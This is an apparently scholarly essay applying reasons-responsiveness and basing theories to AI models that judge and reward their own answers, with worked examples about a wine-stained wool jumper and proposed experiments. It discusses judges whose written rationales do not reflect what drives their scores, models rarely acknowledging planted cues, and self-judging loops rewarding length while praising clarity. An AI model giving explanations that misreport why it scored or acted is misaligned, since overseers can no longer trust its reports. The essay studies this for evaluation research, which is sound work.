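People rely on teachers, referees and doctors who sometimes rationalize, so occasional rationalization doesn't by itself disqualify a judge. How much it matters depends on how often it happens and how good the verdicts are. Human failings are also no excuse for the low rates at which models acknowledge planted cues. (Whether a fair standard has to be one that people can meet is a separate question.)

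The research doesn't show that models and people rationalize by the same mechanism. A shopper may be embarrassed or forgetful, while a language model that cites "clarity" may have learned from human writing that people cite clarity. Such a model would resemble Nisbett and Bellows' observers, who could give the usual explanation without having made the judgment. Their comparison would make a good test for models. One model would judge pairs of answers and predict how various changes would affect its verdicts, and a second model would predict the same effects from the answers and verdicts alone. If the first model predicted no better than the second, its explanations wouldn't be evidence of special access to its own workings.

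Experiments on models can also go further than experiments on people, because an experimenter can rerun the same judgment with one change. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't have the same shopper choose again with the stockings in a new order and no memory of the first choice. With a model, an experimenter could present the same pair of answers 500 times in each order and measure how much position affects that judge's choice between them. Swapping rationales between the two orders, as with planted labels, would then show whether position affected the choice through the stated reasons. The jam experiment would improve too, because one judge could score the same answers with and without analyzing them, which removes any differences between two groups of students.

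The face-swapping experiment would also be easy to run on a model judge, but its results would be harder to interpret. An experimenter could let the judge give an answer a 2, change the 2 to a 4, and ask the judge to explain the score. A person who defends the wrong face has overlooked a conflict with their own memory, but an ordinary language model's only record of its original score is the text. If it defends the 4, it may just be explaining the score it was shown.

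## What it takes for a judgment to respond to reasons

A person can be wrong about why they reached a verdict and still judge well. An experienced nurse may see at a glance that a child is seriously ill and then name the wrong signs when explaining why, but would have reached a different verdict if the child had been healthy. The nurse's judgment is reasons-responsive because, using the same process, the nurse would recognize good reasons for a different verdict and would often change the verdict because of them. A language model judge could likewise give reasons-responsive scores with useless rationales, or the reverse.

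### Recognizing reasons and reacting to them

The term "responsive to reasons" comes from debates about free will. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) ask what kind of control makes people morally responsible for what they do. On their account, a person has this control when the mechanism that actually led to the action, such as deliberation or habit, is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. The ownership condition raises separate problems.

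To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we keep it fixed and ask what the person would do in different circumstances. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, explains that these imagined cases only describe a disposition of the process that actually operated. Similarly, sugar is soluble even if nobody puts it in water.

The account separates receptivity, which is recognizing reasons, from reactivity, which is choosing in line with them. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate receptivity with someone who pays $50 for a concert ticket. If the price had been $5 million, this person should have recognized a sufficient reason not to buy, and it would be baffling if they failed to see that $6 million was also too much. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require the cases in which a person recognizes reasons to form an understandable pattern.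 McKenna (2005) describes their check as an interview in which a sane and reasonable interviewer should be able to make sense of the pattern.

A strongly responsive person would recognize and act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise whenever there was one. Fischer and Ravizza think this standard is too strict, because it would excuse everyone who sees the right thing to do and gives in to temptation. Weak responsiveness requires only one imagined case in which the person does otherwise for a sufficient reason. They think this is too lenient, since a person's responses could still be bizarre. McKenna imagines a woman who would refuse to help a man only if he were wearing a Yankees cap. Adding similar triggers, such as a smell of garlic, wouldn't make her any more sensible. Fischer and Ravizza adopt moderate responsiveness, which combines regular receptivity to reasons with weak reactivity,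 meaning that the person only has to act on a recognized reason in one imagined case.

### From actions to scores

Fischer and Ravizza designed the account to pick out people whom it makes sense to blame, thank or resent. Fischer remarks in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010) that resenting a goldfish would be a category mistake. We can ask whether a model's scores respond to reasons without deciding whether it makes sense to resent the model. Philosophers apply the idea to attitudes as well as actions. In *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons* (2024), Safaei discusses the theory that people are fully rational only if their attitudes are correct responses to their reasons.

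Some of the conditions have to change for a judge. The relevant reasons are those for a higher or lower score, so they needn't include moral reasons, which Fischer and Ravizza require for responsible people. Reactivity must also be much stronger. Weak reactivity suits a theory of responsibility because we want to hold people responsible when they recognize a good reason and ignore it, but a judge that usually did this would be a bad one. A judge's receptivity and reactivity should both be regular, though neither has to be perfect.

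*Against Coercion* (2026) applies the account to language models but uses a weaker standard. It argues that weak responsiveness is enough for both people and artificial agents, and that current models arguably show some already. It also argues that a system can analyze reasons in text without being able to start actions by itself, so a passive system can still respond to reasons. That seems right, and it helps the case for judges, which only produce text. But the weak standard comes from an early sketch in Fischer and Ravizza's book, and they later reject it as too weak. For example, a judge that gave every answer a 4 unless the answer was blank would meet it.

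### A test for judges

Suppose the person with the wine-stained wool jumper wants to use only what is already in the kitchen. The answer says to blot the stain and dab it with cold water and a little dish soap. An experimenter makes one change to the answer at a time and has two judges score each version many times. The average scores might be:

| Change to the answer | Responsive judge | Unresponsive judge |
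|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Recommends bleach instead of soap | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Requires a product the user would have to buy | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Explains why hot water would shrink the wool | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Adds "written by a professional cleaner" | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Repeats the advice at greater length | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The factual error, the missed instruction and the better argument ought to change the score. They move the responsive judge's score in the right direction by an average of $(1.9 + 0.9 + 0.6)/3 \approx 1.13$ points, and the unresponsive judge's by 0.10. The label and the padding, which should have little or no effect, move the responsive judge's score by an average of 0.05 points and the unresponsive judge's by 0.65. Padding wastes the reader's time, so it can justify a small drop in score but not a rise.

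The averages need many runs. If a single score has a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two averages of 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.07. The original self-rewarding procedure used three runs per answer, which would give a standard error of 0.41, large enough to hide several of the effects in the table.

One change of each kind is also too few to reveal a pattern. A judge that marked the answer down for recommending a spoonful of bleach but not a cupful would be as inconsistent as the person who balks at $5 million but not at $6 million. The experimenter should vary the size of each error and include several errors of the same type, such as recommending boiling water, which also ruins wool.

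The table shows only what changes the score, so it can't distinguish a judge that misses an error from one that detects the error but scores the answer as if it weren't there. To tell them apart, the experimenter could write 20 harmful versions of the answer and ask the judge whether each would damage the jumper. If it answers yes for 18 but lowers its score for only 6, it is receptive but not very reactive. However, a direct question may prompt a check that the judge never makes in ordinary scoring, so errors it mentions unprompted are better evidence of receptivity.

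*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports a similar split in healthcare decisions. Models assessed patients' responsibility for behavior such as smoking in much the same way people did, but refused to act on those assessments. This may not be a failure of reactivity, since one can reasonably hold that a patient was responsible for smoking and that their responsibility should not affect treatment.

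Other researchers have run parts of the test on moral questions. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) adds irrelevant details and chat histories to moral cases and checks whether models still pick out the same relevant features. It reports fairly optimistic results and proposes the method for other kinds of evaluation. But responding to reasons also requires changing a judgment when relevant features change, and a judge that gave everything a 4 would pass a test of stability alone. Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, found that several models were significantly worse than people at identifying morally relevant features buried among irrelevant details. According to *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), large models often overreact to particular wording yet stay rigid where people's judgments shift substantially.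 If the people in that study had good reasons to shift, those models did badly both at ignoring irrelevant changes and at responding to relevant ones.

### Four kinds of judge

Whether a rationale drives the score and whether the score responds to quality can vary independently:

| | Score follows quality | Score ignores quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Rationale drives the score** | The judge writes that bleach damages wool, and that sentence lowers the score. | The judge writes stock praise or stock criticism whatever the answer, and the score follows the wording. |
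| **Rationale has no effect** | The judge gives the bleach answer a low score with no written reasons, or with reasons that make no difference. | The score follows the author label, and the rationale is decoration. |

Suppose the boilerplate judge writes "clear and helpful" in 70% of runs and "too brief" in the other 30%, whether it is judging the soap answer or the bleach answer. Its score averages 4.6 after the praise and 3.0 after the criticism. Both answers then average $0.7 \times 4.6 + 0.3 \times 3.0 = 4.12$, even though swapping one rationale for the other changes the score by 1.6 points.

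If an answer can affect the score only through the rationale, and the judge praises the two answers with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the difference between their average scores is

$$(p_1 - p_2)\,(\bar{s}_{\text{praise}} - \bar{s}_{\text{criticism}})$$

A rationale drives the score when the second factor isn't zero. The score responds to quality only if the first factor isn't zero either, so the judge must praise better answers more often. If it praised the soap answer 90% of the time and the bleach answer 10%, their scores would differ by $0.8 \times 1.6 = 1.28$ points on average. Experiments that only edit or swap rationales don't measure the first factor.

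A silent scorer shows the opposite pattern. It might give the soap answer 4.4 and the bleach answer 2.1 whatever rationale it is given. Llama-3.1-8B may come close to this, since it ranked more RewardBench pairs correctly without written reasons than with them.

A rationale that drives the score is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a judgment to respond to reasons. This may sound odd because asking for reasons used to be a good check. As the forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* observes, until recently anything that could speak and reason could also answer for what it said.

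### Objections to separating the two

A silent scorer may be able to respond only to simple reasons. Few models could find a mistake in line 30 of a proof without writing anything down, and small Qwen judges were much more accurate on reasoning problems when they thought before giving a verdict. On tasks like these, a judge may be unable to respond to errors at all unless it writes out reasoning that drives its verdict. This is a good objection to using silent scorers for mathematics, but a weaker one for everyday requests, where written reasoning helped much less.

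The boilerplate judge also doesn't deserve more credit just because its score responds to the reasons it wrote. *Against Coercion* does suggest that a system able to respond to someone else's reasons should be able to respond to its own. But "clear and helpful" is a good reason for a high score only if the answer is clear and helpful, and the judge would respond to that claim whether or not it was true. McKenna explains that Fischer and Ravizza's interviewer is there to show that the person is in tune with reality, which this judge isn't.

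A deeper objection is that a silent scorer's scores could match the reasons without being based on them, whereas Fischer and Ravizza require the person to do otherwise *for* the reason. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a skeptical position on which AI systems act only in accordance with reasons. Part of this worry is testable. A scorer might mark down bleach answers only because they tend to be short. If so, it would give a long bleach answer a high score. It might also have memorized that bleach and wool don't mix. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the facsimile problem, which is this difficulty of distinguishing moral reasoning from patterns reproduced from the training data. To test for memorization, an experimenter could invent a fiber, state in the question that cold water dissolves it, and see whether the score falls when the answer recommends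 cold water.

No such test will satisfy someone who thinks that judging for a reason requires a certain standing among those who exchange reasons. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that sophisticated behavior can't establish that standing, because understanding depends on normative statuses that current models lack. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) concludes that models aren't appropriate subjects of moral responsibility, although we can evaluate their outputs by norms. If these arguments succeed, they count equally against a judge whose written reasons drive its rankings and one that gives only scores, since writing "bleach damages wool" doesn't confer the missing status. That a model samples its output at random doesn't settle whether it responds to reasons either, because an error in the answer it is judging can change the probabilities from which it samples.

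*Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) addresses the philosopher Carolina Sartorio's objection that what a mechanism would do in other circumstances is irrelevant to what actually happened. The objection is fair when applied to a judge's individual scores, because a judge that usually responds to factual errors may still have given a particular score of 2 because of an author label. A driving rationale has an advantage here because it is a readable part of the actual cause, although it may not be the whole cause.

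### Which process to test

The test keeps the mechanism fixed, so the result depends on what counts as the mechanism. This is a known difficulty for Fischer and Ravizza, because it is hard to say when two decisions come from the same kind of process. The philosopher Carl Ginet proposed dropping mechanisms and asking whether the agent, as he actually was, would have responded to reasons. Fischer likes the idea but suspects that it raises a similar problem, since we would need to know which features make up "the agent as he actually was".

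With a judge, we can test the whole model, the written reasoning or whatever evaluates the answer internally for responsiveness, and these tests can give opposite results. The boilerplate judge as a whole is unresponsive, because bleach in the answer doesn't change its score. If we test only the step from the rationale to the score, it may look very responsive, since adding "bleach damages wool" to the rationale could lower the score sharply. It might even have an internal evaluator that detects the bleach, while nothing later in the computation uses the result. This is a realistic possibility, because in the judge circuits that Feldhus and colleagues found, changing the evaluator's signal often didn't change a yes-or-no verdict. The silent scorer is responsive as a whole and presumably has a responsive evaluator, but its written reasoning doesn't affect the score.

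For a self-judging model, the best thing to test for responsiveness to reasons is the model together with its judging prompt and sampling settings, because that combination assigns the scores used in training. The model alone is too broad, since responsiveness under one prompt is weak evidence of responsiveness under another. In the original experiments, the same model agreed with people far less often under the older prompt than under the additive one. A test of only the written reasoning would be too narrow because it would leave out whether the rationale describes the answer correctly. An internal evaluator matters more for repairs, because if it already detects the errors, a developer can work on getting its result into the score.

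This choice also restricts experiments, because Fischer and Ravizza compare only cases in which the same kind of mechanism operates. Kang and colleagues found that inserting an error into a model's reasoning changed how the model processed that reasoning, so such an edit may change the mechanism. Editing the answer before the judge starts avoids this problem. Each round of training also changes the model's parameters, so a judge that passed the test in one round would have to be tested again in the next.

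### From one reason to another

Fischer and Ravizza can accept weak reactivity because they believe that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism able to react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Alfred Mele objected with the example of Fred, whose fear of leaving home is so severe that he hasn't gone out for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. Fred would leave if the house were on fire, so he counts as reactive. In *Replies* (2000), Fischer and Ravizza accept that Fred is morally responsible for staying at home but add that he needn't be blameworthy. Fischer later said he was open to a stronger condition with "spheres of responsiveness", under which reacting only to the most extreme reasons might not count. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) rejects the assumption that reactivity is all of a piece and argues that it divides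 into at least two subsystems.

The assumption is even less plausible for judges. A judge that gives every response a 4 unless it contains dangerous advice resembles Fred, and its reaction to dangerous advice doesn't show that it would react to a missed instruction. So an experimenter has to test each type of reason separately.

Receptivity can have gaps as well. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who recognizes everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. His pattern of recognition is nearly complete, so he seems to count as moderately responsive, yet when he slapped you, he couldn't have recognized your pain as a reason not to. If we reply that this gap makes his whole pattern unintelligible, then he isn't responsible for slapping someone else, Jessica, either, even though he knows that her pain matters.

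A self-judging model might lower its score for every error an experimenter plants and still miss the errors it makes itself. GPT-5, for example, was much more likely to overlook a failure in its own code than in code from unrelated models. In a self-rewarding loop, every answer is the model's own, so the test should include the model's own mistakes on questions with known answers.

Todd and Tognazzini consider two repairs. One rules out gaps like Tony's for all reasons, and the other only within one type of reason, such as reasons about pain. They prefer to add the condition that the mechanism can recognize the reason actually present. Repeated sampling is a good way to test this condition. The judge that noted the bleach problem in 30% of runs can recognize that reason, even though it usually misses it. If a judge never mentioned the bleach in 500 runs, and replacing the bleach with soap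 did not raise the average score, there would be no evidence that the judge could recognize that reason, however well it did on other answers.

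## Whether the judgment is the model's own

A judge can respond to good reasons without exercising any judgment of its own. A teacher who copies a colleague's marks will mark down every error the colleague finds, but the judgments are the colleague's. To say that a self-judging model improves by its own judgment is to assume that its scores belong to it in a way that copied marks don't belong to the copyist. The rationales are the natural evidence for this, and the doubt about them makes a short argument:

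1. A judgment is an agent's own exercise of judgment only if the agent makes it for reasons that it takes to count.
2. A self-judging model's stated reasons are the main evidence of what it takes to count.
3. If those stated reasons don't drive its scores, they aren't evidence of the reasons for which it gave the scores.
4. In that case, the main evidence that the scores are the model's own judgments is gone.

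The conclusion is only about evidence. Let $O$ be the claim that the scores are the model's own judgments, and $E$ the fact that it writes sensible rationales. Then

$$\frac{P(O \mid E)}{P(\text{not } O \mid E)} = \frac{P(O)}{P(\text{not } O)} \times \frac{P(E \mid O)}{P(E \mid \text{not } O)}$$

Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.3 for $O$ and thinks sensible rationales are four times as likely if $O$ is true as if it is false. Reading them raises the probability to 0.63. If the observer then learns that the model would write equally sensible rationales whatever produced its scores, the last fraction becomes 1 and the probability returns to 0.3. It doesn't fall to 0, because a model that writes irrelevant rationales may still have reasons of its own.

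### Having a reason and acting because of it

The requirement that an agent judge *for* its reasons comes from the philosophy of action. Davidson gave the classic account in a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On this account, a reason for an action consists of a favorable attitude toward actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. But someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. In one of Davidson's examples, a cook wants a tasty stew and believes that sage would improve it, but the sage goes in because something jogs the cook's hand.

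A judge could also state a good reason for a score that it gave for a different reason. For example, it might write that bleach damages wool and that harmful advice deserves a low score. Both claims are true, but the judge gave the answer a 2 because the answer was short. The rationale justifies the score but doesn't explain why the judge gave it. Davidson argued that a person acts for a reason only if that reason causes the action. Others disagree, including Carl Ginet, who holds that an intention accompanying the action can settle which reason the person acted on, whether or not the intention caused anything. Ginet's view would help us identify a judge's reason only if we could find out what the judge intended without relying on its rationale.

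The causes Davidson describes, though, are beliefs and attitudes, not sentences. A driver who raises an arm to signal can correctly give that reason a minute later, although giving it had no effect on the arm. Similarly, a model might detect the bleach while reading the answer, and that detection might separately lower the score and produce the sentence about wool. The sentence would then correctly report the reason without affecting the score.

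So the third step of the argument is too strong. Stated reasons can be evidence if they drive the score or if they share a cause with it, and a test that swaps rationales detects only the first. To look for a shared cause, an experimenter could replace the bleach in the answer with soap. If the complaint disappeared and the score rose, both would depend on the bleach, or on something that changed with it. But this test requires changing the answers, so a reader who has only the rationales can't tell a true report from a plausible guess.

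Epistemologists have a parallel requirement for beliefs. It may suit a judge better, since giving an answer a 2 is much like believing that it deserves a 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002) defines basing as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. Philosophers generally think that a justified belief must be based on a reason, so having a good reason isn't enough if the belief isn't based on it.

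Philosophers disagree about what basing is, and the disagreement affects what a rationale can show. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists several accounts. On a causal account, the bleach is the basis of the score of 2 only if the judge's recognition of it helped to cause that score. On a dispositional account, the judge must be disposed to revise the score if it loses that reason. On a third account, the bleach must seem to the judge to be a good reason, and on a fourth, the basis depends on what the judge would say in defense of its score. By that last standard, an explanation that the judge made up afterwards could count as the basis, and the ownership argument would fail. But there is good reason to doubt that standard here, because it would let Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers base their choice on the quality of stockings that were identical.

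### When a reason works in the wrong way

Causation isn't enough either, as Davidson came to see. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief both gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, yet he didn't let go for that reason, or even on purpose. Such "deviant causal chains" are also the most common objection to causal theories of basing, according to a later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

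A judge can have its own version of the climber's nerves. Suppose it writes longer rationales when it has something to criticize, and that a long rationale lowers its score whatever the rationale says. It reads the bleach answer, writes 80 words about damage to wool and gives a 2. The criticism is correct, the score is deserved, and the criticism caused the score, but only by making the paragraph longer. An experimenter could expose this by varying length and content separately:

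| Rationale given to the judge | Judge that follows content | Judge that follows length |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach damages wool, in 80 words | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Bleach damages wool, in 20 words | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Bleach is safe for wool, in 80 words | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Bleach is safe for wool, in 20 words | 4.1 | 4.0 |

Reversing the claim changes the first judge's average by 2 points and the second judge's by 0.2. Shortening the paragraph changes the first judge's average by 0.1 and the second judge's by 1.8. If the experimenter had deleted the criticism instead, the paragraph would have become shorter and the second judge's score would have risen, so the content of the rationale would have seemed to drive the score.

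Tone can produce the same kind of failure, but it is harder to separate from content. "Bleach ruins wool" is gloomier than "bleach slightly weakens wool", but it also makes a stronger claim. The judge might instead lower its score whenever "bleach" and "wool" appear close together, even after writing that bleach does wool no harm. Controlling for length wouldn't detect that.

In 1963 Davidson thought it would be possible to say, without circularity, what it is for a reason to cause an action in the right way. Ten years later he despaired of doing so. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, argues that this defeatism contains a valuable insight. Others are still trying, and Christopher Blake-Turner, in a guide to acting and believing on the basis of reasons, reports that causal theorists have begun to appeal to dispositions.

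A dispositional requirement for a judge might be that its score keeps following the claim when the length, tone and vocabulary change. This would rule out the judges described here, though probably not every possible deviant judge. Experimenters can manage without a complete definition, because a judge that adds 1.8 points for brevity is a clear enough case.

### Reasons the model never states

The weakest part of the ownership argument may be its reliance on stated reasons. People often act for reasons they never state or even think about. Davidson requires only that someone who acts intentionally have attitudes and beliefs from which they could have reasoned to the action, if they had been aware of them and had enough time. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* goes further and describes an imaginary bar that shows its customers subliminal messages about hot pretzels. The customers come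 to believe that the bar sells pretzels, and their belief is plausibly based on messages they don't know they have seen.

So a model's judgments might be its own because of its whole pattern of evaluation. A thousand scores, collected while changing the answers in carefully chosen ways, would reveal more about what the model treats as important than its rationales do. This objection is largely right, so unreliable rationales weaken the case for ownership only to the extent that the case rests on them. At present there is little other evidence, because nobody has mapped a self-judging model's evaluations in this way.

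A pattern in a judge's scores shows what affects them, which may not be what the judge treats as a reason. The unresponsive judge in the earlier test gave an extra 0.6 points for padding. Someone could tell that judge about the 0.6 points, ask whether padding deserves them, and have it score the answers again. If it said no and the effect disappeared, padding had influenced the scores without the judge treating it as a reason. If it said no but kept rewarding padding, its stated view and its scoring would reflect different standards, and it would be unclear which, if either, was the model's own.

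People also rationalize, and we don't usually conclude that their choices belong to someone else. The woman who picked the right-hand stockings made her own choice. A defender of the argument can accept this and still say that, if position determined which pair she picked, her remark about the quality of the knit is no evidence that she was judging quality. The same goes for a model. But we have more evidence of other kinds about people. We know people who keep promises even when it hurts them, return to the same concerns for decades and regret their mistakes, so one false explanation gives us little reason to doubt that their judgments are their own. And when Morris and colleagues asked people how much each feature of a home had mattered to them, the answers were often right.

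Another objection is that the standards aren't the model's because developers wrote the rubric. But a driving examiner didn't write the driving test, and still has to judge whether a candidate pulled out too close to a cyclist. The additive rubric leaves room for such judgment, especially in its fifth point, which is awarded for an expert and closely tailored answer. The judgment that a drive fails the test is the examiner's own, but an examiner who thinks the test is foolish can make it without believing that the candidate drives badly. Similarly, when a model applies a rubric well, its verdicts under the rubric may be its own even if it doesn't share the values behind it. This matters if the verdicts are supposed to express the model's values.

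### Whether a model can take anything as a reason

The most radical objection is that the model makes no judgment for its rationales to be evidence of. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* argues that a model's outputs have meaning only for the people who read them. When someone looks into the yard and thinks "there is a dog", the thought means something to that person, and they are mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer showing 22 degrees is about the temperature only because we read it that way, and if it is wrong, it is broken rather than mistaken. On this view, models are like the thermometer, and they also can't own what they produce. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and in another justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding.

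If this is right, the scores aren't the model's own judgments, even if its rationales drive every one of them. The experiments would still help predict and repair a judge's behavior, but they couldn't show that the judgments are its own.

The best reply comes from functionalism, the theory that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. *Against Coercion* defends this view of language models and argues that critics confuse the training objective, predicting the next word, with the mechanism a model develops to achieve it. For a functionalist, a model takes the bleach as a reason if it has a state with the right causes and effects. The state must arise when the answer recommends bleach and go away when the model is told that the jumper is cotton, and it must lower the score and show up in the explanation. This makes the experiments more relevant, because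 they test whether any state plays that role.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* replies that the right inputs and outputs don't make a state meaningful for the system that has it. No experiment described so far could settle that dispute. But the complaint about promises is partly testable. An experimenter could show a judge two of its own conflicting verdicts and check whether it revises one and carries the revision over to similar answers. A judge that did this consistently would at least behave as if its verdicts committed it to something.

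### Dispositions that someone else put there

Developers supply the rubric, and through training they also give the model its dispositions to find one answer better than another. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) argues that responsiveness to reasons isn't enough for responsibility, because someone could secretly produce it in a person by hypnosis or brain stimulation. He and Ravizza therefore also require that the mechanism a person acts from be the person's own. They think people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from it, which involves having certain beliefs about their own agency and its effects on the world, and Fischer adds that saying certain things isn't enough.

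Fischer and Ravizza imagine Mary, a firm supporter of abortion rights. A surgeon secretly implants a set of preferences that makes her oppose abortion. The new preferences respond to reasons, so she would support abortion if she recognized a good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza think Mary isn't responsible for what she does from these preferences, at least until she takes responsibility for them, perhaps by learning about the surgery and accepting the result. Michael Bratman, whose criticisms they are answering, thinks the surgeon may simply have created a responsible agent. He also suggests that our reaction may depend on whether we think reasons are objective. Fischer and Ravizza reply that it still matters how a person came to be connected to those reasons.

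Bratman's suggestion is somewhat persuasive when applied to judges. If a judge reliably finds the errors in proofs, the origin of its ability does not seem to count against it, since a student's ability also comes from teachers. But when a judge prefers one style of consolation to another, its training looks more like Mary's surgery.

The timing of the interference may matter too. In an argument by Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists press a button just before Professor Plum reasons about what to do, which makes his reasoning so selfish that he decides to kill someone. In another version, they intervene only at the beginning of his life, when they design him. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in either case, and that ordinary causal determination rules out responsibility too. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he explains that Fischer accepts responsibility in the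 design case but not when the manipulation is direct, because then the mechanism that produces the decision isn't Plum's own.

These positions have different implications for a judge. An experimenter who steers a model's activations while it scores an answer is pressing the button, so on Fischer's view the resulting score isn't the model's own. The training that precedes the self-judging loop is more like initial design, since there was no earlier judge with convictions to overwrite. Later rounds do alter an existing judge, as the surgeon altered Mary, although the alterations follow from scores that the earlier judge gave. On Fischer's view, then, trained-in dispositions needn't prevent ownership. On Pereboom's, design is as damaging as direct manipulation, so a judge whose rationales drove its scores would be no more responsible for them than one whose rationales did nothing. (He is writing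 about moral responsibility, and a judgment could perhaps be someone's own in a weaker sense.)

Fischer and Ravizza's condition would be hard to apply to a model even if it were correct. A surgeon who can implant Mary's preferences could presumably also implant the belief that they are hers. Developers have similar control over a model, because training shapes both its scores and what it says about itself. They could train it to write "I stand by my scores", or to deny that it makes judgments at all. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that Phil, a philosopher who has decided that nobody is morally responsible, isn't responsible himself because he doesn't see himself that way. By the same reasoning, a developer could remove a model's ownership of its scores by changing its beliefs about itself, without changing any score.

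Fischer says he could give up this subjective element if necessary. If the element stays, we need to know what a model believes about its own agency, and the obvious evidence is again what the model says. But its statement that it stands by its scores may have as little to do with its scoring as an idle rationale does. Fischer and Ravizza's account also doesn't settle whether a judge keeps the same mechanism from one round of training to the next.

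### What it would mean for a model to shape its own values

A self-judging model shapes its own values in the sense that its scores determine the training pairs, which change what its successor tends to write. But it can cause this change without choosing it. Davidson describes flipping a switch, which turns on the light and, unknown to him, alerts a prowler. This is one action, but his reason explains only why he turned on the light, not why he alerted the prowler. Similarly, when a judge gives an answer a 4, it also helps to label a training pair and alter the next model. The original judging prompt asks for a short justification and a score, not for a decision about how the next model should write. Even if clarity is the judge's reason for the 4, the judge may have no reason for making its successor write more clearly.

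If the scores follow something that the rationales don't mention, the model isn't even passing on the standard it states. Suppose the clarity $q$ and length $\ell$ of its answers vary independently along bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that its score is $s = 0.6q + 0.8\ell$. The best of four answers then outscores the worst by 2.06 on average. Since the loop trains on exactly those two, the average differences between winner and loser are

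$$E[q_w - q_l] = 0.6 \times 2.06 \approx 1.24, \qquad E[\ell_w - \ell_l] = 0.8 \times 2.06 \approx 1.65$$

Winners are somewhat clearer than losers and longer by a wider margin. If the score depended on length alone, and length and clarity were uncorrelated, the average difference in clarity would be 0, even if every rationale praised clarity and never mentioned length. Training would strengthen the preference for length, while the rationales could continue to praise clarity. If clear answers also tended to be longer, with a correlation of 0.5, winners would be clearer by about 1.03, but this difference would disappear once the model learned to add length without adding clarity.

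The political philosopher John Rawls held that being a person includes the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good. Drawing on Rawls, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that an AI system could in principle do this without being conscious, though they don't think current systems have the capacities he requires. On their account, a system pursues its conception only if it is reliably disposed to be guided by it. They also suggest that a system might be alienated from its good if its underlying processes failed to express the values it identifies with. A judge that gives clarity as its reason but ranks longer text higher would be close to this kind of alienation, if it has values at all.

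*Against Coercion* holds that a system changes its own character freely only if the change comes from within, accords with its higher-order goals, and fits its existing values and stable preferences. A self-judging loop meets this condition only in part, because the developers choose the rubric, the training method and the number of rounds. The model mainly contributes the scores. If those scores depend on answer length while the model's higher-order goal is clarity, the resulting change doesn't accord with that goal, even though no outsider picked the winning answers.

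This could also matter for how developers ought to treat a model, if models can be wronged. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses Emma, an imagined AI whose developer gives her values that condone how it treats her. This may wrong her if she has no opportunity to reflect on her values and change them. Self-judging would not give her that opportunity if unstated factors decided the scores, because the loop would then change her values without her having reflected on them. A developer might still claim that it did, and her rationales would make it look as though she had reflected.
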